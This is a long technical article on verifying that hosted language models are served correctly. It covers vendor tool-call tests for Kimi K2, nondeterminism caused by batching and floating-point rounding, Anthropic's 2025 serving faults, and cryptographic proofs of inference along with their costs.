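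The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into the same problem on a larger scale. It publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies host them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. The company released a test that focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes for other software to search the web or run a program. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, the test sends Moonshot's prompts to a vendor, records when the model calls a tool and in what format, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

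The developer who wrote vLLM's account ran this test on the official weights. Moonshot's two services had made 1,286 and 1,301 successful tool calls in 4,000 requests each, with no format errors. Running the same weights on vLLM produced only 218 successful calls. A customer who got that result from a vendor could easily have concluded that the vendor was running a much weaker model.

The developer traced the difference to three faults:

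- vLLM left out a setting that adds a marker at the end of the prompt to show that the assistant should now reply. Without the marker, the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the prompt template printed the programming notation for that list into the prompt.
- The software that reads tool calls discarded valid ones if their identifiers departed slightly from the official format.

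The missing marker and the printed list were configuration errors. The discarded tool calls were a different kind of failure, because the model had produced usable answers that the software did not deliver. After Moonshot updated the template, successful calls rose to 1,007 according to the page's results table, or 971 according to its text.

That was still short of Moonshot's figure, and the remaining gap raises the question of what "Kimi K2" refers to. The model on vLLM sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service has a component, the Enforcer, that prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce. The service also rewrites the identifiers of earlier tool calls into the standard format before the model reads them. A vendor that ran the published weights and template without these additions could pass a check of every published file and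 still provide a service that behaves differently from Moonshot's.

Moonshot later extended its test to six checks, which it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post released with Kimi K2.6. Wrong sampling settings had caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. The first check therefore confirms that a vendor enforces the right settings, and the vendor has to pass it before the others begin. Another check uses competition mathematics problems with very long answers, because short tests can miss damage from quantisation and faults in the cache that holds the model's earlier work. All six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

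These checks narrow down the cause of a difference better than a single test of all the answers, but they don't identify the weights. The vLLM developer found the most serious fault by building the prompt by hand and sending it to a lower-level interface, which bypassed the template code and removed most of the failures. An outside customer can do the same only if the vendor offers such an interface. Comparing internal values, or repeating the sampling with a shared seed, would give the customer more evidence, but both need the vendor's cooperation.

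## What it means for a computation to be correct

Suppose the hosting company gives the lender the weights, the full prompt, the settings and the seed. The lender repeats the run on its own machine and gets "approve", where the company got "decline". Both may have run the model without error, because rounding can differ slightly between honest runs, and on a borderline application that difference can change the answer.

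A computation is correct only relative to a specification. When two parties run the same model on the same input and get different answers, both answers may be correct if the parties agreed only on the model and on switching sampling off. At most one can be correct if they also agreed on the chip, the software and the order of every addition.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The result of a sum then depends on how we group it:

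- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Language models usually run in shorter number formats, where the order of addition can change the result even for ordinary numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 1 and 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 comes first, the total stays at 1 because each small number is too small to change it. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

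A forward pass contains many long sums, and the order of the additions in each one depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. It also depends on the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each sum to a single core. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their subtotals. In the BF16 example, one core working from left to right computes (1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 and gets 1, while two cores might compute 1 + (0.0016 + 0.0027) and get 1.0078125.

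The answer to a loan application can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers even with sampling switched off. A graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times produces the same bits every time, and the forward pass of a language model normally has no step that depends on which core finishes first. This counts against the popular explanation that answers vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers, but no single customer controls that set.

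To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with sampling switched off (greedy decoding). The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

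The choice of chip can also affect a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. At one place where two answers diverged, the model assigned probabilities of 49.75 per cent to "know" and 43.91 per cent to "have" in the first run, and 46.64 per cent and 46.65 per cent in the second.

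Average accuracy can hide these changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at three levels of server load. Its accuracy stayed between 94.6 and 94.9 per cent, but the wording changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. A smaller Qwen model's final answer changed on 33. If a model were used to decide loan applications, each changed answer could affect whether someone gets a loan.

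Batching can also affect an answer in ways other than changing the order of addition. Some models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if the experts have limited capacity, which ones a token reaches can depend on the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues mention a similar problem with some 8-bit formats, where the software chooses one scale for the whole batch, so a very large number in one customer's request changes the rounding in another's.

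### Removing the effect of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It had to change only three kinds of operation in the forward pass: matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales a list of values) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For attention, the new kernel fixes the size of each piece of a sum instead of the number of pieces. It always splits a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of sometimes four of 250 and sometimes two of 500. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

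The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels depends on what one measures. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20 per cent of its speed. A test job of 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 per cent. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its own batch-invariant kernels have "minimal performance overhead", though this is a developer's claim about its own system.

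vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, both offer a batch-invariant mode, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Xin and colleagues measured how long these modes take per output token and got 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal figure. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times. It keeps the fast kernels, many of which are already batch-invariant, and fixes the few values that the serving program would otherwise read from the batch when it chooses among them. These are the developers' own comparisons, and the largest gaps come from runs in which the queue of waiting requests kept growing. When they gave each system a load it could handle, the older modes still took at least twice as long as Detent in the two cases they report. Detent also needs tuning for the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch, settings tuned for short chats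 made a server of long documents more than four times slower than the right settings.

If these figures hold up elsewhere, speed is no longer a strong reason for a provider to refuse to offer repeatable answers. The provider still has to keep the rest of the set-up fixed.

### What a complete specification contains

The formula in the first section, y = S(F(W, x; c), s), has no separate variable for the chip or the batch. Xin and colleagues write a run as y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B), where x is the prompt and s is the seed. M is the model's code and weights, D is the deployment (including the serving program and the processors), T is Detent's fixed values, and B is the state of the batch. A run is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y. The specification must include T because different choices of T can produce different text from the same model.

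For two parties to get the same bits, they need to agree on the following:

- Model files: hashes of the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration files.
- Input: the exact tokens the network receives, including the template and any hidden instructions.
- Number formats: the precision of the stored weights, of the arithmetic and of the cache that holds earlier work.
- Software: the serving program, its libraries and its kernels, with version numbers.
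- Hardware: the model of chip, the number of chips and how the network is divided among them.
- Batching: kernels and settings that make the batch irrelevant, or a record of the batch itself.
- Sampling: the rule, the temperature, any limits on which tokens are eligible, the random number generator and the seed.
- Stopping: the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer.

To check a computation by repeating it, the prover and verifier must agree on which conditions to fix and how to compare the outputs. Experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) give some idea of how strict the conditions must be. Repeated runs of the same inputs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format, kernel variant and division of the computation among chips were all fixed. Minor firmware differences did not affect the results, but major updates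 to a kernel library changed the network's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. Adding other requests to the batch usually changed these values too.

The list is less critical when the computation uses 32-bit numbers, but it is still needed. Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit computation reduced the variation in accuracy to practically zero on AIME 2024, but a little remained for most models on the larger problem sets.

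### Exact equality or a tolerance

With everything on the list fixed, checking is in principle a simple matter of repeating the run and comparing the bits. A single difference means somebody departed from the specification. However, an honest company using a different chip would fail this check, and few companies use only one kind of chip.

A verifier can instead accept any output close enough to the reference. Karvonen and colleagues measure closeness with the totals that decide each token. In the loan example, one seed gave "decline" a total of 2.3, "approve" 1.9 and "refer" 0.0. The gap between the total for the verifier's choice and the total for the company's is zero if the company returned "decline", 0.4 if it returned "approve" and 2.3 if it returned "refer". The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs. In Karvonen and colleagues'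 tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed.

Someone has to decide which runs count as honest, and that decision determines which deviations fall within the tolerance. When Karvonen and colleagues counted runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on two types of Nvidia processor as honest, their standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most probable tokens 1 per cent of the time. The score detected both within a few thousand tokens when provider and verifier used the same set-up. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also improved detection. For the same model, a run in Hugging Face's software with the correct weights and settings differed from the reference about as much as a run that stored its cache in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from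 the honest group, and they say that users must decide for themselves whether such differences are acceptable.

A tolerance also gives a malicious provider some freedom. If "decline" has a total of 2.300 and "approve" 2.299, rounding alone could produce either, so the company can pick the one it prefers. A check that averages over thousands of tokens can also miss a large discrepancy on one word. Exact equality is therefore much better for the lender, who cares about single decisions, wherever the company can support it. A tolerance is usually good enough for checking that a host hasn't quietly lowered the precision of its weights.

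### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Requiring exactly equal outputs from all three is hardly practical. Anthropic says it aims to give users responses of the same quality on each, which in effect allows outputs to differ within a tolerance. The three faults mentioned in the first section lasted for weeks under that standard. There is no indication in the company's account that the weights were wrong.

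| Fault | What failed | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some short requests went to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A change meant to increase speed gave high probabilities to tokens that should be rare | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 August; ended by 2 September |
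| Compiler | The software that finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 August; withdrawn from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault was rare until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Two days later, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16 per cent. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so the errors were concentrated among some users. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Anthropic gave no comparable figures for the other two faults.

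Anthropic's models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and whether the bug appeared also depended on whether debugging tools were running.

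Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to notice the problem. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores barely moved. Symptoms varied between platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. The company has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

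Whether the compiler fault was an incorrect computation depends on the specification. It clearly was if the specification is a mathematical rule, such as "draw from the most probable tokens". But if the specification is "whatever this software produces on this chip", the faulty answers were correct, and a verifier with an identical system and batch might have reproduced them bit for bit. The original precision mismatch turned out to be the expected behaviour of a compiler setting that is on by default. Engineers could show that the approximate method was at fault partly because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. A check against an independent implementation can find bugs that an exact repetition would reproduce without revealing, so a provider worried about its own software has reason to use both.

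### A correct value and the work behind it

Even a perfect match with the specification shows only that the value is right, not how it was computed. Someone who knows that 10,403 = 101 × 103 can prove it by multiplying, but the proof doesn't show that anyone factored 10,403, because they may have started with 101 and 103. Likewise, the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 whether one performs 99 additions or computes 100 × 101 / 2.

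The same is true of a model's answer. If the lender submits the same file twice with the same seed and settings, the company can store the first answer and return it the second time. The stored answer is exactly what the specified procedure would produce, so proof of computation holds even though the company ran no forward pass for the second request.

Inference Labs' *Proof-of-Inference*, the documentation of a commercial zero-knowledge proof system, makes the stronger claim that the company's proof guarantees that an AI model performed the inference and that the answer was "not looked up from a table, copied, or calculated through other means". The process it describes converts the model into a set of equations, usually in whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problem. The machine that answers a request records all the intermediate values and produces a proof that they satisfy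 the equations.

Such a proof excludes a table of wrong answers, but not a table of right ones. A machine could run the model once, keep the answer with its intermediate values, and use them to prove the same answer again next week. If nothing in the protocol ties a proof to a new request, the machine could send the old proof. Nor can the proof exclude an answer "calculated through other means", for the same reason as in the sum to 100: any shortcut that arrives at the same values satisfies the same equations. Inference Labs can fairly claim only that the answer agrees with the model. Its network gives higher scores for faster proofs, so a machine with stored values would have an advantage unless other rules prevent it.

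Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that when a model's weights are secret, a provider can give valid proofs for a model of the declared size while doing far less computation than that size suggests. They stress that the proofs are still sound. The committed weights do yield the answer, which is all that the proof was meant to establish. Their result does not cover public weights, so it would not affect the lender's open-weight model, whose weights are fixed by the developer's published hash.

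The lender has little reason to care how much computing went into an answer. It wants the named model's decision on this file, and a correct stored answer is as useful as a new one. The amount of computing matters when money or rules depend on it. A customer who pays by processor time, or pays more for a larger model, can be overcharged even if every answer is provably correct. Gong and colleagues note that many pricing and governance schemes tie costs and quotas to a model's declared size. A regulator who used inference proofs to estimate how much computing a company had done could get the total badly wrong, and would need separate evidence, such as records of how long the chips ran and how much power they used.

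## Cryptographic proofs that a model was run correctly

Repeating the whole run to confirm "decline" would take the lender a lot of computation. With a cryptographic proof, the hosting company does extra work so that the lender can check the answer with little computation. This is possible because some calculations take far longer to carry out than to check. In some systems, the lender also learns nothing about the weights.

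### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The lender can check this without multiplying A by B. The method is Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds:

1. The lender picks a random vector r, say (1, 2).
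2. It computes B × r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23).
3. It multiplies A by that result and gets (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
4. It computes C × r = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143), which matches.

If the company had changed the 50 in C to 51, step 4 would give (63, 145) and the test would fail. With r = (1, 0), the false C would have passed, because r multiplies the second column of C by zero. The company must therefore commit to C before it learns r. Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If the lender draws each entry of r at random from the p possible values, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p.

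Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, while checking the product with Freivalds' test takes 3n². At n = 8,192, the check takes about 200 million multiplications instead of 550 billion, or roughly 2,700 times fewer.

However, the lender still has to read every number in all three matrices. B contains the weights, which the owner of a closed model won't share.

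### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without reading all of its terms. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones. A polynomial in 30 variables has about a billion such inputs, but the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

Take g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₁, modulo 101. Its values at the eight inputs add up to 18, and the prover claims this total. In the first round, the prover writes X in place of x₁ and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, which gives 14X + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 16, and sees that they add up to 18. It then picks a random number, 5, and computes 14 × 5 + 2 = 72. Now the prover has to show that g adds up to 72 when x₁ is 5. Each later round removes another variable in the same way:

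| Round | The prover sends | The verifier checks | Random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14X + 2 | 2 + 16 = 18 | 5 | 72 |
| 2 | 12X + 30 | 30 + 42 = 72 | 4 | 78 |
| 3 | 8X + 35 | 35 + 43 = 78 | 6 | 83 |

After the third round no variables remain. The verifier computes g(5, 4, 6) = 20 + 48 + 15 = 83 itself and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 19 instead. It can't send 14X + 2, because the verifier would get 18, so it might send 15X + 2. The true and false polynomials agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. If it picks 5, for example, the prover has to defend 77 instead of 72. The verifier computes the last value itself, so the prover can escape detection only if the verifier picks a point where the true and false polynomials agree in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree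 d agree at no more than d points. With n rounds and |F| numbers to choose from, the soundness error is at most nd/|F|, which is 3/101 here, or about 3 per cent.

Real systems choose from far more numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an open-source system that proves that Qwen language models were run correctly and draws most of its random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴. With a set that large, thirty rounds with polynomials of degree 3 would have an error below 10⁻³⁵.

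### From one sum to a whole network

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sum-check applies once the matrices are written as polynomials. The prover does this by extending each matrix linearly beyond its rows and columns. For example, the top row of B, (5, 6), becomes 5 + X, which is 5 at X = 0, 6 at X = 1 and 8 at X = 3.

The rows and columns of the earlier matrices are numbered 0 and 1. The lender picks a random point outside them, say row 2 and column 3, where the extension of C equals 100. Extending A to row 2 gives (5, 6), and extending B to column 3 gives (8, 10). If C is the right product, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100, which it does.

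This sum has only two terms, so sum-check takes one round. The prover sends (5 + X)(8 + 2X), multiplied out as 2X² + 18X + 40. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100. If the lender then picks 4, it has only two numbers left to check, 9 for A and 16 for B. Matrices with 8,192 rows and columns would need 13 rounds, after which the lender would still check one value for each matrix.

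A is the output of the previous layer, so the next sum-check starts from the claim about its value. In Sable, the proof works backwards in this way from the answer to the prompt. Peng and colleagues note that many proof systems for neural networks use such protocols because the networks consist of layers. B contains the weights, and the prover has to support the claim about B with a commitment. For an n × n product, the prover's extra work grows only with n², on top of the n³ work of computing the product.

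*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies a check closer to Freivalds' test to ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. The check combines all the entries of a matrix into one number, using powers of a single random number as multipliers.

### Lookup tables for softmax

Sum-check handles addition and multiplication, but a language model also uses functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities with exponentials. Provers usually replace the exponentials with lookup tables. In the loan example, the scores were 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, which are 0, 0.5 and 1.8 below the highest. A table of e⁻ˣ, multiplied by 1,024 and rounded, gives 1,024, 621 and 169 for these differences. Dividing each entry by their total, 1,814, gives 56, 34 and 9 per cent, as before.

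The prover has to show that every value it used really is in the table. Solberg's system does this with a method called LogUp, which turns each value into a fraction. If the table contains 1, 3 and 5, and the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3 again, the following holds for every Z:

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

The left side lists the lookups, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z. If the prover had used 4, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4), and no term on the right could match it. For a function, the prover first uses a random multiplier to merge each input and its output into one number, so that a correct input paired with a wrong output also fails.

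LogUp checks lookups by adding up fractions modulo a prime p. It can miss an invalid lookup that is repeated exactly p times, because the p copies of its fraction add up to zero. Sable's prime is slightly over two billion, and a run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, which keeps each group smaller than p, and proves each group's total separately.

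A table can be precise enough to leave the model's quality almost unchanged. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) used tables with 65,536 entries on three small language models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01 per cent. Polynomial approximations more than doubled perplexity in the same experiment, though Wang did not tune them as other systems do.

A transformer repeats the same few kinds of operation many times, so developers can build a proof for each kind and combine them. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with reusable operators, and *ZKTorch* (2025) compiles a model into proofs and accumulates them in parallel.

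### Committing to the weights

At the end of the matrix example, the prover had to show that the extension of B has the value 16 at the chosen point. It can do this with a polynomial commitment, which lets it commit to the weights once and later prove the value of their polynomial at any point the verifier picks. A Merkle tree alone is not enough, because it opens individual weights and the extension's value depends on all four.

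Sable does this by repeated folding. With the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8, extending each pair to column 3 turns (5, 6) into 8 and (7, 8) into 10. Extending (8, 10) to row 4 then gives 16. The prover commits to each stage with a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens a few random positions to check the folding. A prover who changed only one weight might escape this check, so the system first encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which is an error-correcting code. This doubles the length of the data and makes the encodings of any two different sets of weights differ in more than half of their positions.

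Each opened position reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, and therefore restricts Sable to open-weight models. So a cryptographic proof is not necessarily a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only short.

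FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026, does hide the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), its commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to prepare a new one. Song's successor design has no such limit because it covers every value that depends on the weights with fresh randomness in each proof. FlashProve leaves the model's architecture visible, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time needed to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

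### Making the proof non-interactive

In the protocol described so far, the lender sends a random number in every round. A record of the exchange would not convince a court, because the lender and the company could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. The company would also have to be online for every check.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the lender's random numbers with hashes. In the sum-check example, the prover would hash the claimed total and the polynomial 14X + 2, and use the result as the first random number. The prover can't choose a polynomial to suit that number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check at any time.

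A dishonest prover can still try different messages until one produces a favorable hash. In the example modulo 101, a few dozen attempts would probably be enough. A prover that computes Q hashes can raise the soundness error by a factor of at most Q. Sable's error is 2⁻¹⁰³, so 2⁶⁰ attempts give a chance of success of at most 2⁻⁴³, about one in nine trillion.

This calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random. In 2025, cryptographers showed that for some protocols of this type, an attacker can design a computation for which the non-interactive version accepts a false result. The usual answer is that the attack needs a computation specially designed to contain the hash function, whereas a language model's architecture is public, fixed in advance and doesn't compute that hash. Compressing a proof by proving that a verifier accepted it, as Solberg plans to do, requires more care because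 the verifier's computation does include the hash.

### What exactly the proof establishes

A valid proof establishes that the prover knows weights W which match the published commitment and which, run through the public architecture on the input x, give the output y. In the notation of the first section:

Commit(W) = C and y = S(F(W, x; c), s)

The verifier knows the commitment C, the architecture, the configuration c, the seed s, the answer y and usually x. Beyond this, in a zero-knowledge system it learns only that "some W consistent with" the commitment "takes x to y", as Wang writes in the account of NanoZK.

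A commitment is much shorter than the weights, so in principle many sets of weights could match it, even though nobody can find a second one. A proof that matching weights exist would therefore be almost useless. The protocols instead guarantee that the prover "knows" matching weights, meaning that anyone who can produce a valid proof actually has them.

The configuration has to include the rule for stopping, as it does in Sable. Otherwise, if the model wrote "decline unless the applicant provides a guarantor" and the company delivered only "decline", the shorter text would pass because it is a correct beginning of the model's output. Solberg says that FlashProve's check accepts replies shortened in this way, although Solberg is describing a competitor.

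Someone other than the company has to supply a hash of the lookup tables, as with the reference for the weights, because a company that chose its own tables could distort the probabilities and still produce a valid proof. The statement doesn't include the model's product name or the amount of computing behind the answer. Researchers use the same techniques to prove benchmark scores and, in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the training of a model.

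### What proofs cost

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In January 2023, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. A year later, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang) handled a language model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) used the much smaller GPT-2, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete answers from GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. The table lists only measured times.

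| System | What the proof covers | Hardware | Measured proving time | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens | One A100 graphics processor | 803 seconds per pass | No comparable figure |
| Qu and colleagues, zkGPT | GPT-2, one token | Processor with 32 threads | 21.8 seconds per token | 101 KB |
| Wang, ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix product from DeepSeek-V3, for 24 tokens | Workstation processor | 204,138 seconds (2.4 days) for this one product | 32–36 KB, 0.3 seconds |
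| Wang, NanoZK | One layer of width 128 | One server processor | 94.2 seconds per layer | 5.7 KB |
| Gailly and colleagues, DeepProve | GPT-2, whole answer | One machine | 0.34 seconds per token | 1–3.7 seconds |
| Gailly and colleagues, DeepProve | Gemma 3, whole answer | One machine | 0.70 seconds per token | 1–3.7 seconds |
| Help Net Security on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters), up to 1,024 tokens | One H100 graphics processor | 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB, 17 seconds |
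| Solberg, Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, prompt and answer of 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 92.5 seconds per sequence | 135 MiB, 19 seconds |

The units differ too much for a simple ranking. FlashProve's rate counts all the tokens it processes. Its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token.

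ZK-DeepSeek took 2.4 days (204,138 seconds) to prove a product that needs only 88 million multiplications. By the paper's breakdown, about 195,000 of those seconds went into proofs about the weights. Wang says the system can reuse these proofs, so later runs would need about two and a half hours for the same product. That is still far too slow for a model with dozens of layers, and nobody has timed a proof of the whole model. Wang's program ran on an ordinary processor, and the gain of "several orders of magnitude" from graphics processors is a forecast.

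NanoZK's most quoted figures are also projections. Above a width of 128, a full layer needed more than the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. Wang estimated that a layer as wide as GPT-2's would take 68 seconds on a graphics processor and all 12 layers about 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 processors at once. The estimate assumes, based on another company's benchmark, that a graphics processor would speed up the main operation 15 to 30 times.

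Other reported speeds have less evidence behind them. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, according to Infobae, but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's results as early and from a single H100. It also mentions a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model without describing the experiment. Infobae also cites Anthropic's figure that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model.

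Proving an answer still takes much more computing time than producing it. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times the graphics-processor time that vLLM needed to process the same text. Proving with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running Sable's own version of the model. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which Solberg has not tested at this size, a proof for the lender's 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 14 cents and take a little over three minutes. A lender could easily afford that for each loan decision, but it would add a lot to the cost of an ordinary chat.

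The type of commitment explains much of the difference in proof size. NanoZK and zkLLM use commitments based on elliptic curves, which produce smaller proofs than the hash-based commitments in Sable and FlashProve. NanoZK's commitments would be insecure against a large quantum computer.

### The estimate of 18 days

zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds already covers a pass over about 2,000 tokens. The often repeated estimate that proving one long answer would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days, comes from multiplying those 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens, which counts the length of the text twice.

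Solberg's comparison with zkLLM confirms that zkLLM's 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. Solberg reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token. Dividing the 803 seconds by 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, then comparing the result with Sable's time, gives exactly that range. If the 803 seconds had covered a single token, Sable would be more than 80,000 times faster.

The estimate doesn't hold, because the company doesn't have to start again for each new token. It can reuse the commitment to the weights, as Sable does for any number of proofs. And although the model writes an answer one token at a time, the company can prove the whole answer with one pass over the finished text. Suppose the prompt has five tokens and the answer has three. The company runs the network once over the first seven tokens. The scores at each position depend only on that token and the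 ones before it, so they are the same as when the model was writing. The proof then shows that the scores at positions five, six and seven lead to the three tokens of the answer.

That final step also detects when a company writes its own answer and runs the right model over it, because the sampler would have picked a different token. Gailly and colleagues likewise prove the finished sequence rather than the whole generation process.

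A zkLLM proof of a 2,000-token text should therefore take about 13 minutes. A complete proof might take longer, since Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM handles only certain components, such as softmax. Each token would need a separate proof only if a customer insisted on checking it before the next appeared.

### The model in the proof and the model in service

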